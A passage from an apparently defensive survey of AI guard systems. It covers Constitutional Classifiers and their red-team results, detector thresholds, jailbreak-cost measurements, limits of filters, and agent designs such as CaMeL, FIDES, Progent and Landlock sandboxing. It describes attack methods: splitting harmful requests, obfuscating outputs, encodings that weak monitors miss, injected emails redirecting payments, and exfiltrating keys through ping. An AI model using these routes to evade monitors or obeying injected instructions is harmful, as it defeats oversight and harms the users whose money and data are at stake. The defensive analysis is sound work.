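One report did appear to succeed on everything because of a software error. The classifier worked, but after it flagged an answer, the ordinary code around it sent users up to 128 more tokens.

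Willison objected to the goal itself, writing that a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* makes a similar point about more recent models, and says that an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. The focus on universal jailbreaks makes most sense for an amateur who needs help throughout, because an expert stuck on one step needs only one answer.

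The prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was also far too strict for a commercial product, since it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built smaller classifiers with a longer list of harmless topics, new thresholds and rules about chemical weapons only. In automated tests, these cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%. They raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

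Anthropic then ran a public challenge of eight questions until 10 February 2025. Four participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the campaign's prompts to measure what each safeguard contributed, and found that the classifiers made much more difference than the model's safety training. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate is low, probably because attackers had reworded many questions so heavily that even an unguarded model no longer gave the harmful answer.

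### Thresholds and rare attacks

A guard produces a score, and its developer chooses the threshold above which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. Because real attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can block more innocent users than attackers, which makes the threshold hard to choose.

Suppose 1 document in 10,000 carries an injection. A detector has 99% recall, so it flags 99% of the injections, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it also flags 1% of clean documents. Out of a million documents, 100 carry an injection and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

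99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%.

In general, if π is the share of documents with an injection, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Better recall barely helps, since a detector that caught all 100 injections would still be right in only 0.99% of its alarms. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million documents | Share of alarms that are correct |
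|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 16.5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49.7% |

The table assumes that recall stays at 99%. In practice, a developer who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms also misses more attacks.

The calculation also depends on how well the main model resists injections. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections. At that rate, about 0.2 of the 100 injections would succeed without a detector, so a detector that blocked everything it flagged would disrupt 9,999 legitimate documents to prevent, on average, less than one successful attack. This could still be worthwhile if a successful attack were disastrous, or if real attackers were much better than OpenAI's automated one.

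A developer also can't simply buy the best detector and copy its published settings. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared detectors based on vocabulary, meaning and structural signs, such as text that imitates a system prompt, as well as neural classifiers trained for the task. It tested the detectors on data like their training data and on several unfamiliar kinds. The neural classifiers did best overall, but a simpler vocabulary-based detector remained competitive on a benchmark with harmless text that resembles attacks. The structural signs gave small gains in some conditions, including at low false-alarm rates on harder data.

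Akinrele and Gowda also distinguish between ranking texts by risk and deciding which ones to flag. A detector can score most attacks higher than most harmless texts and still perform badly at a threshold strict enough for everyday use. Many published results cover only the ranking. Deciding is hard when words such as "ignore" and "system" are common in both attacks and ordinary emails about software. Earlier research cited in the paper found that some detectors flagged harmless prompts just for containing such words.

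False alarms are less of a problem if an alarm sends the text to a slower, more accurate check instead of immediately blocking it.

### Chaining the stages

The newer Constitutional Classifiers work this way. Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, first found two classes of attack that got past the earlier design. Reconstruction attacks break up a harmful request within a longer text, and output obfuscation attacks disguise the answer. Both made the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the difference between these two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

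The first change replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, because an answer that looks innocent alone can look suspicious next to its question. The existing input classifier could do this job without special training. In human testing, attackers found serious failures about half as often as before, but classification took 50% more computation.

To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It screened every exchange and passed on about 10% of them. An alarm at this stage led only to a second check, so the developer could set the first classifier's threshold low.

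The final version replaces this small classifier with a probe, which raised two problems in training. One was that a brief spike in the score could stop a harmless answer, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. The other came from the labels, which apply to whole exchanges. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns dangerous. A standard loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, although it contains nothing harmful. The researchers therefore gave each position t the weight

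w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score at that position, the sum covers all positions and τ is a constant, set to 1. A position with a score of +3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is expensive.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The system combines the two scores:

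z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

On a set of past jailbreak attempts, the probe and classifier together outperformed a pair of ordinary classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the probe and classifier making less similar mistakes, since their scores agreed less often than those from two classifiers. This is some evidence that a separate check adds something new, although the more distinctive check here was the probe, which is inside the model.

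Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 to test it on real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or fewer than 1 in 100 of those escalated. That ratio is about as poor as the injection detector's, but here most of the false alarms only used some extra computation.

In the human tests, a serious failure meant a single attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half of the unguarded model's score. A universal jailbreak had to get it to answer all eight.

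| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Serious failures found | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in a chain | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

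The clearest result is that the new design uses less compute. If the older design still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%. The improvement in false refusals is smaller than it first appears. The 2026 paper compares its rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. The final system failed once in 198,000 attempts, which is very little to calculate a rate from. If it were no better than the chain of two classifiers, we would expect 1.7 failures and would see one or none about half the time. Even at the older design's failure rate, we would see one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties between tests. Attackers found no universal jailbreak in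 1,736 hours against the final system, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-classifier chain, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How long a universal jailbreak takes

Since testers keep finding failures, some measure how much work it takes to find one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks AI systems in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, using a publicly known weakness. Finding one in the second took over 7 hours and required a new attack. AISI attributes such gains to faster repairs and extra layers of protection, including better safety training and real-time monitors such as Constitutional Classifiers.

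It had nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Protection was also uneven, because a guard built for biology may not block harmful requests on other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives jailbreak times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

These are AISI's most recent published times, but the pattern seems to have continued since. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

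*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000. The costs for the four models differed more than a hundredfold, so an attacker who can choose between them will start with the one that is cheapest to jailbreak.

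### What a filter cannot do even in principle

*LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* (David Glukhov and colleagues, 2023) argues that better engineering can't fully solve the problem. The argument rests on a classic result in computer science, that no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do. Language models can write programs, so no filter can correctly judge the meaning of every possible output. This rules out a perfect filter, but not one that is allowed some errors or that refuses whatever it can't interpret.

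Their second argument is more practical. A user can split a harmful request into harmless parts, ask about them separately and combine the answers. To stop this, a filter that sees one part at a time would have to block harmless questions, even from people who have no interest in the other parts. The argument assumes that the user has enough expertise to divide the problem and reassemble the answers, and that nobody connects the requests. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes this kind of attack, with permitted steps spread over several sessions, accounts and products.

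In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Sarah Ball and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models there are harmful prompts that no filter with less computing power than the model can tell from harmless ones. Such a prompt is like a locked box that takes a fixed amount of work to open. The model can do the work and read the contents, but the filter has to decide before it could finish.

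The proof shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that every current model will decode a hidden prompt and obey it, or how often attackers could exploit this. It also concerns filters outside the model, so it doesn't directly apply to a probe, which reads the model's activations after the model has done the decoding. But most guards are smaller than the models they watch, because a guard of equal size would roughly double the cost. AISI describes a more ordinary version of the risk, in which a capable model and an attacker communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't understand.

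### Making attacks more expensive

Defenders of guard models mostly accept these limits, but reply that a filter doesn't have to stop every attack to be worth having, because serious misuse usually takes many steps. OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to slow down anyone seeking help with biological or chemical weapons, because it assumes they would need repeated, tailored advice.

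Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model, meant only to illustrate the effect. Their most successful attacker got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of completing a project that needs a detailed answer at each of ten steps is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, but a real attacker could retry a failed step or find the answer elsewhere.

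Account bans make retrying harder. Anthropic let its testers continue after being caught, and in the first campaign it counted people as active only if the classifier had blocked them at least three times. Someone who loses an account after a few blocked attempts can't easily make the thousands that a new jailbreak may require. They would need many new accounts, and each one could give the developer more evidence about their method.

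Information about accounts also helps a developer judge which alarms are likely to be correct. With the detector from the earlier example, about 1% of alarms are correct when 1 item in 10,000 is an attack. Among accounts already under suspicion, perhaps 1 item in 100 is an attack, and half of the alarms would then be correct. A developer can therefore justify stricter rules for those accounts. OpenAI does something similar with Astra, which refuses a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk, including most that could help with either attack or defence. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context on those users, which should help them detect harmful requests split into harmless parts.

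Developers can keep the most dangerous capabilities from the general public. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted organisations more freedom to use Astra for defensive security work, and the company plans to widen that access gradually as it improves its verification. Whether a request is allowed then depends partly on who makes it, as well as on its content. This also makes trusted accounts worth stealing, a risk OpenAI acknowledges.

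These measures won't stop a patient attacker with money. Seven hours is a small part of a project that takes months, and a working jailbreak can be shared. The measures also depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can switch off any guard that came with it, and the developer can't ban them or repair their copy. AISI argues for strong safeguards on the leading systems because they give governments and companies time to prepare before other developers reproduce a new capability, which usually happens within a few years and at lower cost.

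Account measures do much less against indirect injection, because the account belongs to the victim. If the stranger's email tricks the assistant into making a suspicious payment, banning the account would punish the woman who wanted to pay her plumber, and the stranger could still send the same email to someone else.

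## The view that fixed rules should decide which tool calls run

The woman who wants to pay her plumber needs any payment to the stranger's account to fail. A rule outside the model can ensure this, even if no software recognises the stranger's email as an attack.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general case that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security at the action boundary, meaning every interface through which the agent can affect files, commands, networks or stored data. On this view, an attempted theft that the software blocks is not a security failure. The paper also doubts that training will ever make this boundary unnecessary. Attackers repeatedly broke the defences researchers built into image classifiers, and the paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past models trained to separate instructions from data.

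Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, give a short proof that supports the same view. Suppose an assistant receives the same text twice, once from the plumber and once from an impostor. A fixed defence that relies only on the model's input must treat the two cases alike, so it either pays the impostor or refuses the plumber. The cases differ in who wrote the email, which a mail server may be able to identify even when the text doesn't reveal it. They also prove that, conversely, permissions alone can't determine which of two allowed actions the user wanted, so the agent still needs a model to choose.

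Explicit rules are also easier to maintain than a model's learned behavior. A person can explain a refusal by pointing to the rule behind it. If engineers make the rules stricter, everything the rules used to forbid stays forbidden, whereas a retrained model may allow calls it used to refuse.

Fixed rules are hard to write. "Do not share sensitive data" is clear enough in English, but a formal policy needs a definition of "sensitive" that a program can apply, and the right definition depends on the situation.

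### A limit on refunds

The simplest rule is a cap on a number. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes a customer-support agent that Google built as a demonstration. The agent reads return requests, calculates deductions for restocking and records refunds in a database. In the attack, a customer with a $149 order instructs the agent to refund $10,000.

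A developer could write in the system prompt that a refund must never exceed the value of the order. But a customer's message might override that instruction, and a model update might change how well the model follows it. Google therefore puts a gateway between the agent and the systems it can affect. The gateway checks each proposed action against fixed rules, including transaction limits, and blocks a $10,000 refund that exceeds the limit. Google recommends automated tests of these rules whenever a developer changes the prompt or the model.

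The gateway also searches incoming messages for known jailbreak patterns. This is much weaker protection than the limit on amounts, because an attacker can reword a message to avoid the patterns, but $10,000 is over the limit however the message is worded.

The limit works because the developer can decide in advance what a reasonable refund is. The plumber's invoice is harder because the correct account number appears only in an email, so nobody can write it into a rule beforehand.

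### Keeping the planner away from the inbox

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the task and can call tools, but never reads outside content. The quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a name such as $email-summary-1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then have the software display $email-summary-1 without reading the summary.

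The stranger's instruction now reaches only a model that can't send money, but it can still affect what that model writes. If the privileged model has the quarantined model find the plumber's account number, the stranger's email may cause the quarantined model to return a different number, and the privileged model will pass that number to the payment tool without seeing it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw, which was new to him.

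*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists Willison's design as one of six ways to keep untrusted text from triggering consequential actions.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice from the list, if the attacker writes the request |
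| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside content | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads | Corrupt a value that the privileged model passes on |
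| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action taken before the deletion |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss. Under the second pattern, the assistant settles on two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or a recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule that the boss receives. Map-reduce suits a recruiter's tool for scoring CVs because a hidden instruction in one CV can improve that candidate's result but can't affect anyone else's.

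These guarantees come from restricting what an agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. The restrictions take little away from a chatbot that handles three kinds of customer query, but they rule out much of what a company would want from an assistant for everything in a person's inbox.

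### Rules on tool names and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent's design alone and put a check between the agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each one allows or forbids a particular tool, under conditions on its arguments:

```
allow read_emails     when recent = 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to = alice
```

Progent applies any "forbid" rules first and blocks every call that no rule allows. In the running example, Alice asks her agent to carry out a to-do list from an email: summarise her 20 most recent emails and post the summary to her Slack account. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent follows this instruction and calls the email tool, but no rule in the policy allows that tool, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

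Conditions on arguments matter because a harmless-looking tool can do harm when given the wrong arguments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not before running ping, which tests whether another computer responds. Instructions hidden in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged, which delivered them to the attacker.

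Writing a separate policy for every request would be impractical for a person, so Progent has a language model do it. The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything else. It then proposes changes as the agent learns more, such as restricting messages to Alice's Slack name once the agent has looked it up.

An injection could influence these later proposals, so Progent compares each new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only if

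A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, can check this exactly because the rules are symbolic. Any change that adds a permission needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. In their tests, only 6% of changes added permissions.

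On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on utility. On a second benchmark, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools.

The researchers approved every added permission automatically here, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects well on the model that wrote the policies, but the formal guarantee contributed little to it. When a person reviewed the first policy and each added permission, the rate on AgentDojo was 0%. With the first policy frozen, it was 2.5%, so much of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before it could read any attack. The main tests used static attacks.

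Progent doesn't fully solve the invoice problem. The first policy could allow payments to any account, which would let the stranger's instruction through. The policy could instead forbid payments until the assistant has found the invoice, but the assistant would then need approval for an account number that might have come from either email, and the rule doesn't record which.

### Labels that follow the data

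Information-flow control records exactly this kind of history. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system called FIDES, developed at Microsoft. Every piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. When the software derives a new value z from x and y, two rules determine its labels:

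- **Integrity.** z takes the lowest integrity of its inputs, so it is trusted only if x and y both are.
- **Confidentiality.** Only people who may read both inputs may read z, so readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

For example, suppose the user and her plumber may read the invoice, and the user and her accountant may read her bank statement. A note based on both documents may go only to the user.

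FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. Under its integrity policy, a consequential call can run only if the model chose it in a trusted context and all of its arguments are trusted. Under its confidentiality policy, a call that sends data can run only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers. The confidentiality policy can't stop an injection from influencing the agent, but it limits where the agent can send private information. Developers can relax the integrity policy for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing its text to draw on an untrusted web page.

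#### How the labels spread

There is still no reliable way to tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once the assistant has read one email from an outsider, its context is untrusted, and so is every later tool call, including a genuine payment to the plumber. The set of permitted readers shrinks in the same way. If only the user and the sender may read each of ten emails from different people, only the user may read a summary of all ten. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. When every value has the most restrictive labels, the labels no longer help distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

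Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. The table gives each agent's utility without an attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, policies enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies alone halved the basic agent's average, from 84% to 42%. Travel was the exception because the policies let many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked.

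FIDES recovers some of the loss by hiding data. If a tool returns a value that would make the context untrusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, as in Willison's design. Trusted values stay visible. A quarantined model can process the hidden values, but its answers are stored in variables too.

#### Making exceptions

Sometimes the agent must read a variable's contents before it can choose the next step. Information-flow control allows two kinds of exception for this. Endorsement lets the system treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose, and declassification lets it release a specified piece of secret data.

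An attacker could use the exception too. FIDES can reduce this risk by limiting how much information passes through. Suppose a user asks her assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planner sees this one-bit answer, and a policy can permit a calendar entry based on it. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A malicious email can still cause a wrong answer or a false meeting, but one bit is too small to carry a new instruction to the planner.

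#### What the tests found

By Costa and colleagues' count, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without policies, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, all in Slack, but the researchers excluded them after inspection. They attribute such differences to blocked attempts that the benchmark scored as successes, actions that the policies permitted, and attacks that only altered text. The zero therefore means that no attack in the benchmark made the agent take an action that the policies prohibited, though attackers may still have influenced the results.

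The way the researchers assigned labels also helped. They marked a type of data, such as the body of an email, as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A developer protecting a real inbox must decide which sources to trust without knowing where the attacks will come from.

FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average with its policies on, about 8 percentage points more than the basic agent under the same restrictions. With the reasoning model o1, its lead grew to 16 points, because o1 was better at working with variables. Some failures were intended. Many of the bank tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which a system designed to prevent injections has good reason to refuse.

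### The plumber's invoice in CaMeL

Google DeepMind built CaMeL to fix the flaw in Willison's design. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of that design. FIDES chooses its steps one at a time, while CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python before it has access to any outside content. A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line and tracks where each value came from.

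Willison illustrates this with a program that finds a colleague's address in an email and sends him a reminder. A similar program for the plumber's invoice might look like this:

```
email   = search_inbox("plumber invoice")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", email)
send_payment(to = invoice.account, amount = invoice.amount)
```

The interpreter attaches tags to each value, which CaMeL calls capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it.

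| Value | Where it came from | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search words | The user's request | Trusted | The user |
| email | Whoever wrote to the user | Untrusted | The user and the sender |
| invoice.account | The quarantined model, from the email | Untrusted | The user and the sender |
| invoice.amount | The quarantined model, from the email | Untrusted | The user and the sender |

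Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the relevant tags against a policy. For this task, the policy could be:

```
search_inbox:  always allow
send_payment:  allow if "to" came from the user's request
               or is one of her saved payees;
               otherwise ask her to confirm
```

Suppose the search returns the stranger's email instead of the plumber's. An instruction in the email to make a second payment has no effect, because the program contains only one payment and the privileged model never reads the email. An instruction to forward the inbox or delete messages also fails, because the program has no step for either and the quarantined model that reads the instruction can't call tools.

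The stranger can still get the quarantined model to extract the wrong account number. The plain dual-LLM design would then make the payment. CaMeL tags the number as coming from an email, and because it doesn't match a saved payee, the software asks the user before paying. She has to notice that the account isn't the plumber's. If she has never paid him before, his real account number triggers the same question, so the policy can't help her tell the two apart.

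The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an account number is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model on the user's computer could do it. The company that hosts the larger model would then see the request but not the email.

Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI. In his view, a detector that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. CaMeL's developers claim strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft, and say it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". They also say it doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Users have to write and maintain policies, and people who see too many requests for confirmation may start approving everything. Willison shares the worry about policies, as he still finds the permission system for Amazon's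 cloud hard to master after two decades in application security.

### Accepting a value because of its source

In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to make such systems block fewer legitimate actions. They start from the fact that existing software can often prove where data came from. For instance, a mail system can authenticate a sender's address, and a bank keeps its own record of past transfers. An attacker can claim in an email to be the user's plumber, but that doesn't change the authenticated address.

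ROPE works in three steps:

1. Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and some trusted facts about her account. It then selects a rule for each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. The rule might require a value from the request itself, from a source that the user named, or from her own protected records.
2. While the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of everything the agent reads, using information from the platform and never the content itself.
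3. Before any action that changes something, a fixed program checks that each value under such a rule appears in full in a source that the rule accepts. An address at evil.com doesn't pass just because a trusted email mentions notevil.com.

If the user asks her assistant to pay the invoice her plumber emailed, ROPE could accept an account number sent from his authenticated email address. It would reject a stranger's number and accept the plumber's without asking her, even if she had never paid him before. The system would need a trustworthy record of his address, perhaps from her contacts.

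ROPE also doesn't fix the agent's plan in advance. In one test, a user said John had emailed her about updating a code repository and asked the agent to follow his instructions. A competing defence, DRIFT, refused because John's steps weren't in the plan it had made from her request. ROPE let the agent carry out the steps and checked the sensitive values in each one.

Ma and colleagues tested their system, ROPE, on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents often have to revise their plans. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%, but it also reduced task completion from 46.7% to 36.7%. The agent completed 18.3% of tasks with DRIFT, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. CaMeL probably did so badly because it relies on a program written in advance, while the benchmark emphasises replanning. The comparison comes from ROPE's own developers, but it suggests that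 good results on AgentDojo may not carry over to less predictable work.

The guarantee covers where a value came from, not whether the agent uses it correctly. If the plumber's emails mention two account numbers, an injection could still steer the payment to the wrong one. The check can also reject correct values, such as a total the agent calculated from two genuine invoices that appears in neither.

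### Permission from everyone who influenced the action

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose a rule that needs no new policy language. Their system, Conflux, records every person whose information influenced an action, and allows the action only if all of them have permission to take it. Many organisations already keep the necessary permissions in their access-control systems. If X is the set of people involved and P(u) is the set of actions open to person u, the agent may take only the actions in

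⋂ P(u), for all u in X.

Each additional person can remove actions from this set but never add any. An injected email therefore can't expand what the agent is allowed to do, even if the system doesn't recognise it as an attack.

This works well in an office. If Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with information from Ben's report, the update goes ahead when both of them have permission to edit the record. It works badly for the invoice. The plumber supplied the account number, but he has no more right than the stranger to make payments from the user's account, so Conflux would block the honest payment along with the fraudulent one. A recorded delegation could in principle solve this, but the current system doesn't enable it.

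Under this rule, the order of an agent's steps matters. An agent that reads an outsider's document may lose permission to take an action that it could have taken before reading. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning for this by acting before reading or by opening the document in a separate branch of the task.

The paper proves that the rule prevents anyone from gaining authority through the agent, provided that the software records every influence accurately and checks every action. It doesn't claim that agents remain useful under the rule. Its AgentDojo runs involved only reading, so it has no benchmark evidence on the actions the rule is meant to control.

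### FIDES in Microsoft's toolkit

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The announcement says most agents in production rely on a warning in the system prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions. Developers have to turn FIDES on, so its release doesn't show how many agents use it.

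The announcement gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker submits a public report with instructions to read a file of secret keys and post its contents as a comment. The agent may read the file, but FIDES then labels the agent's context private. Because the comment tool accepts only public information, the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. The file's label triggers this response even if the model has fully accepted the attacker's instructions.

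Microsoft lists several limitations. The software treats data from any unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label leaves a gap in the protection. By default it hides untrusted text from the main model, but if a developer turns that off, one bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted. The approval request names the tool and the label that caused the block, but does not show the user how the labels combined.

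Microsoft advises developers to skip FIDES for agents that have no privileged tools, where the worst outcome is a wrong answer rather than a wrong action. Most chatbot jailbreaks fall into that category. Shi and colleagues likewise say that Progent can't prevent attacks that affect only an agent's text.

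## The view that the operating system and network should contain the agent

A list of permitted tools suits an assistant that reads email and pays bills, because each tool does one kind of thing. A coding agent, however, usually has a tool that can run any command its user could type. It uses this tool to test the programs it writes and, increasingly, to run throwaway scripts for other jobs. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team (staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses), explains why checking tool calls is not enough for such an agent. A gateway can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't control what the program does afterwards or which other programs it starts.

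Suppose a rule lets an agent run a project's tests. The command stays the same, but the tests are code that the agent may have just edited. If an injection gets the agent to add code that reads the developer's secret keys, the permitted command will run that code. According to NVIDIA, attackers often use an approved tool in this way to reach a restricted one.

The operating system is better placed to contain an agent because every program depends on it to open a file or a network connection, whatever started the program, so nobody has to predict the commands or recognise the attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that the same boundary applies whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker, a model's mistake or a model pursuing the wrong goal.

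### One file write and one network request

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A running program, or process, can do calculations by itself, but it has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call, to open a file, start another process or use the network.

Suppose a coding agent on a Linux computer runs a poisoned test. The test tries to add a line to .zshrc, a file in the developer's home folder whose commands run whenever she opens a terminal.

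1. The test makes a system call to open the file for writing.
2. The kernel runs a seccomp filter, a short program that examines the type of call and its arguments. The filter can refuse whole types of call, such as those that load new code into the kernel, but most programs need to open files, so it lets this one through.
3. The kernel makes its ordinary permission check. The agent runs under the developer's account and she owns the file, so the check passes.
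4. Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process restrict itself, compares the file's location with a list of permitted folders. The list includes the project folder but not the home folder, so the kernel refuses the call.
5. The test receives an error, and the file stays as it was.

Seccomp couldn't have made the decision in step 4. The system call contains only a pointer to the path in memory, and seccomp filters can't follow pointers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this limit as a protection, because a program could otherwise change the data after the filter checked it and before the kernel used it.

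The agent can't remove the Landlock rules either. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, explains that a restricted process can add further restrictions but never lift existing ones, and that every process it starts inherits them. If it has accumulated policies P_1 to P_n, it can open only the files in

P_1 ∩ P_2 ∩ … ∩ P_n.

Progent's permissions also shrink automatically, but a person can approve an expansion. Landlock has no such exception for a running process.

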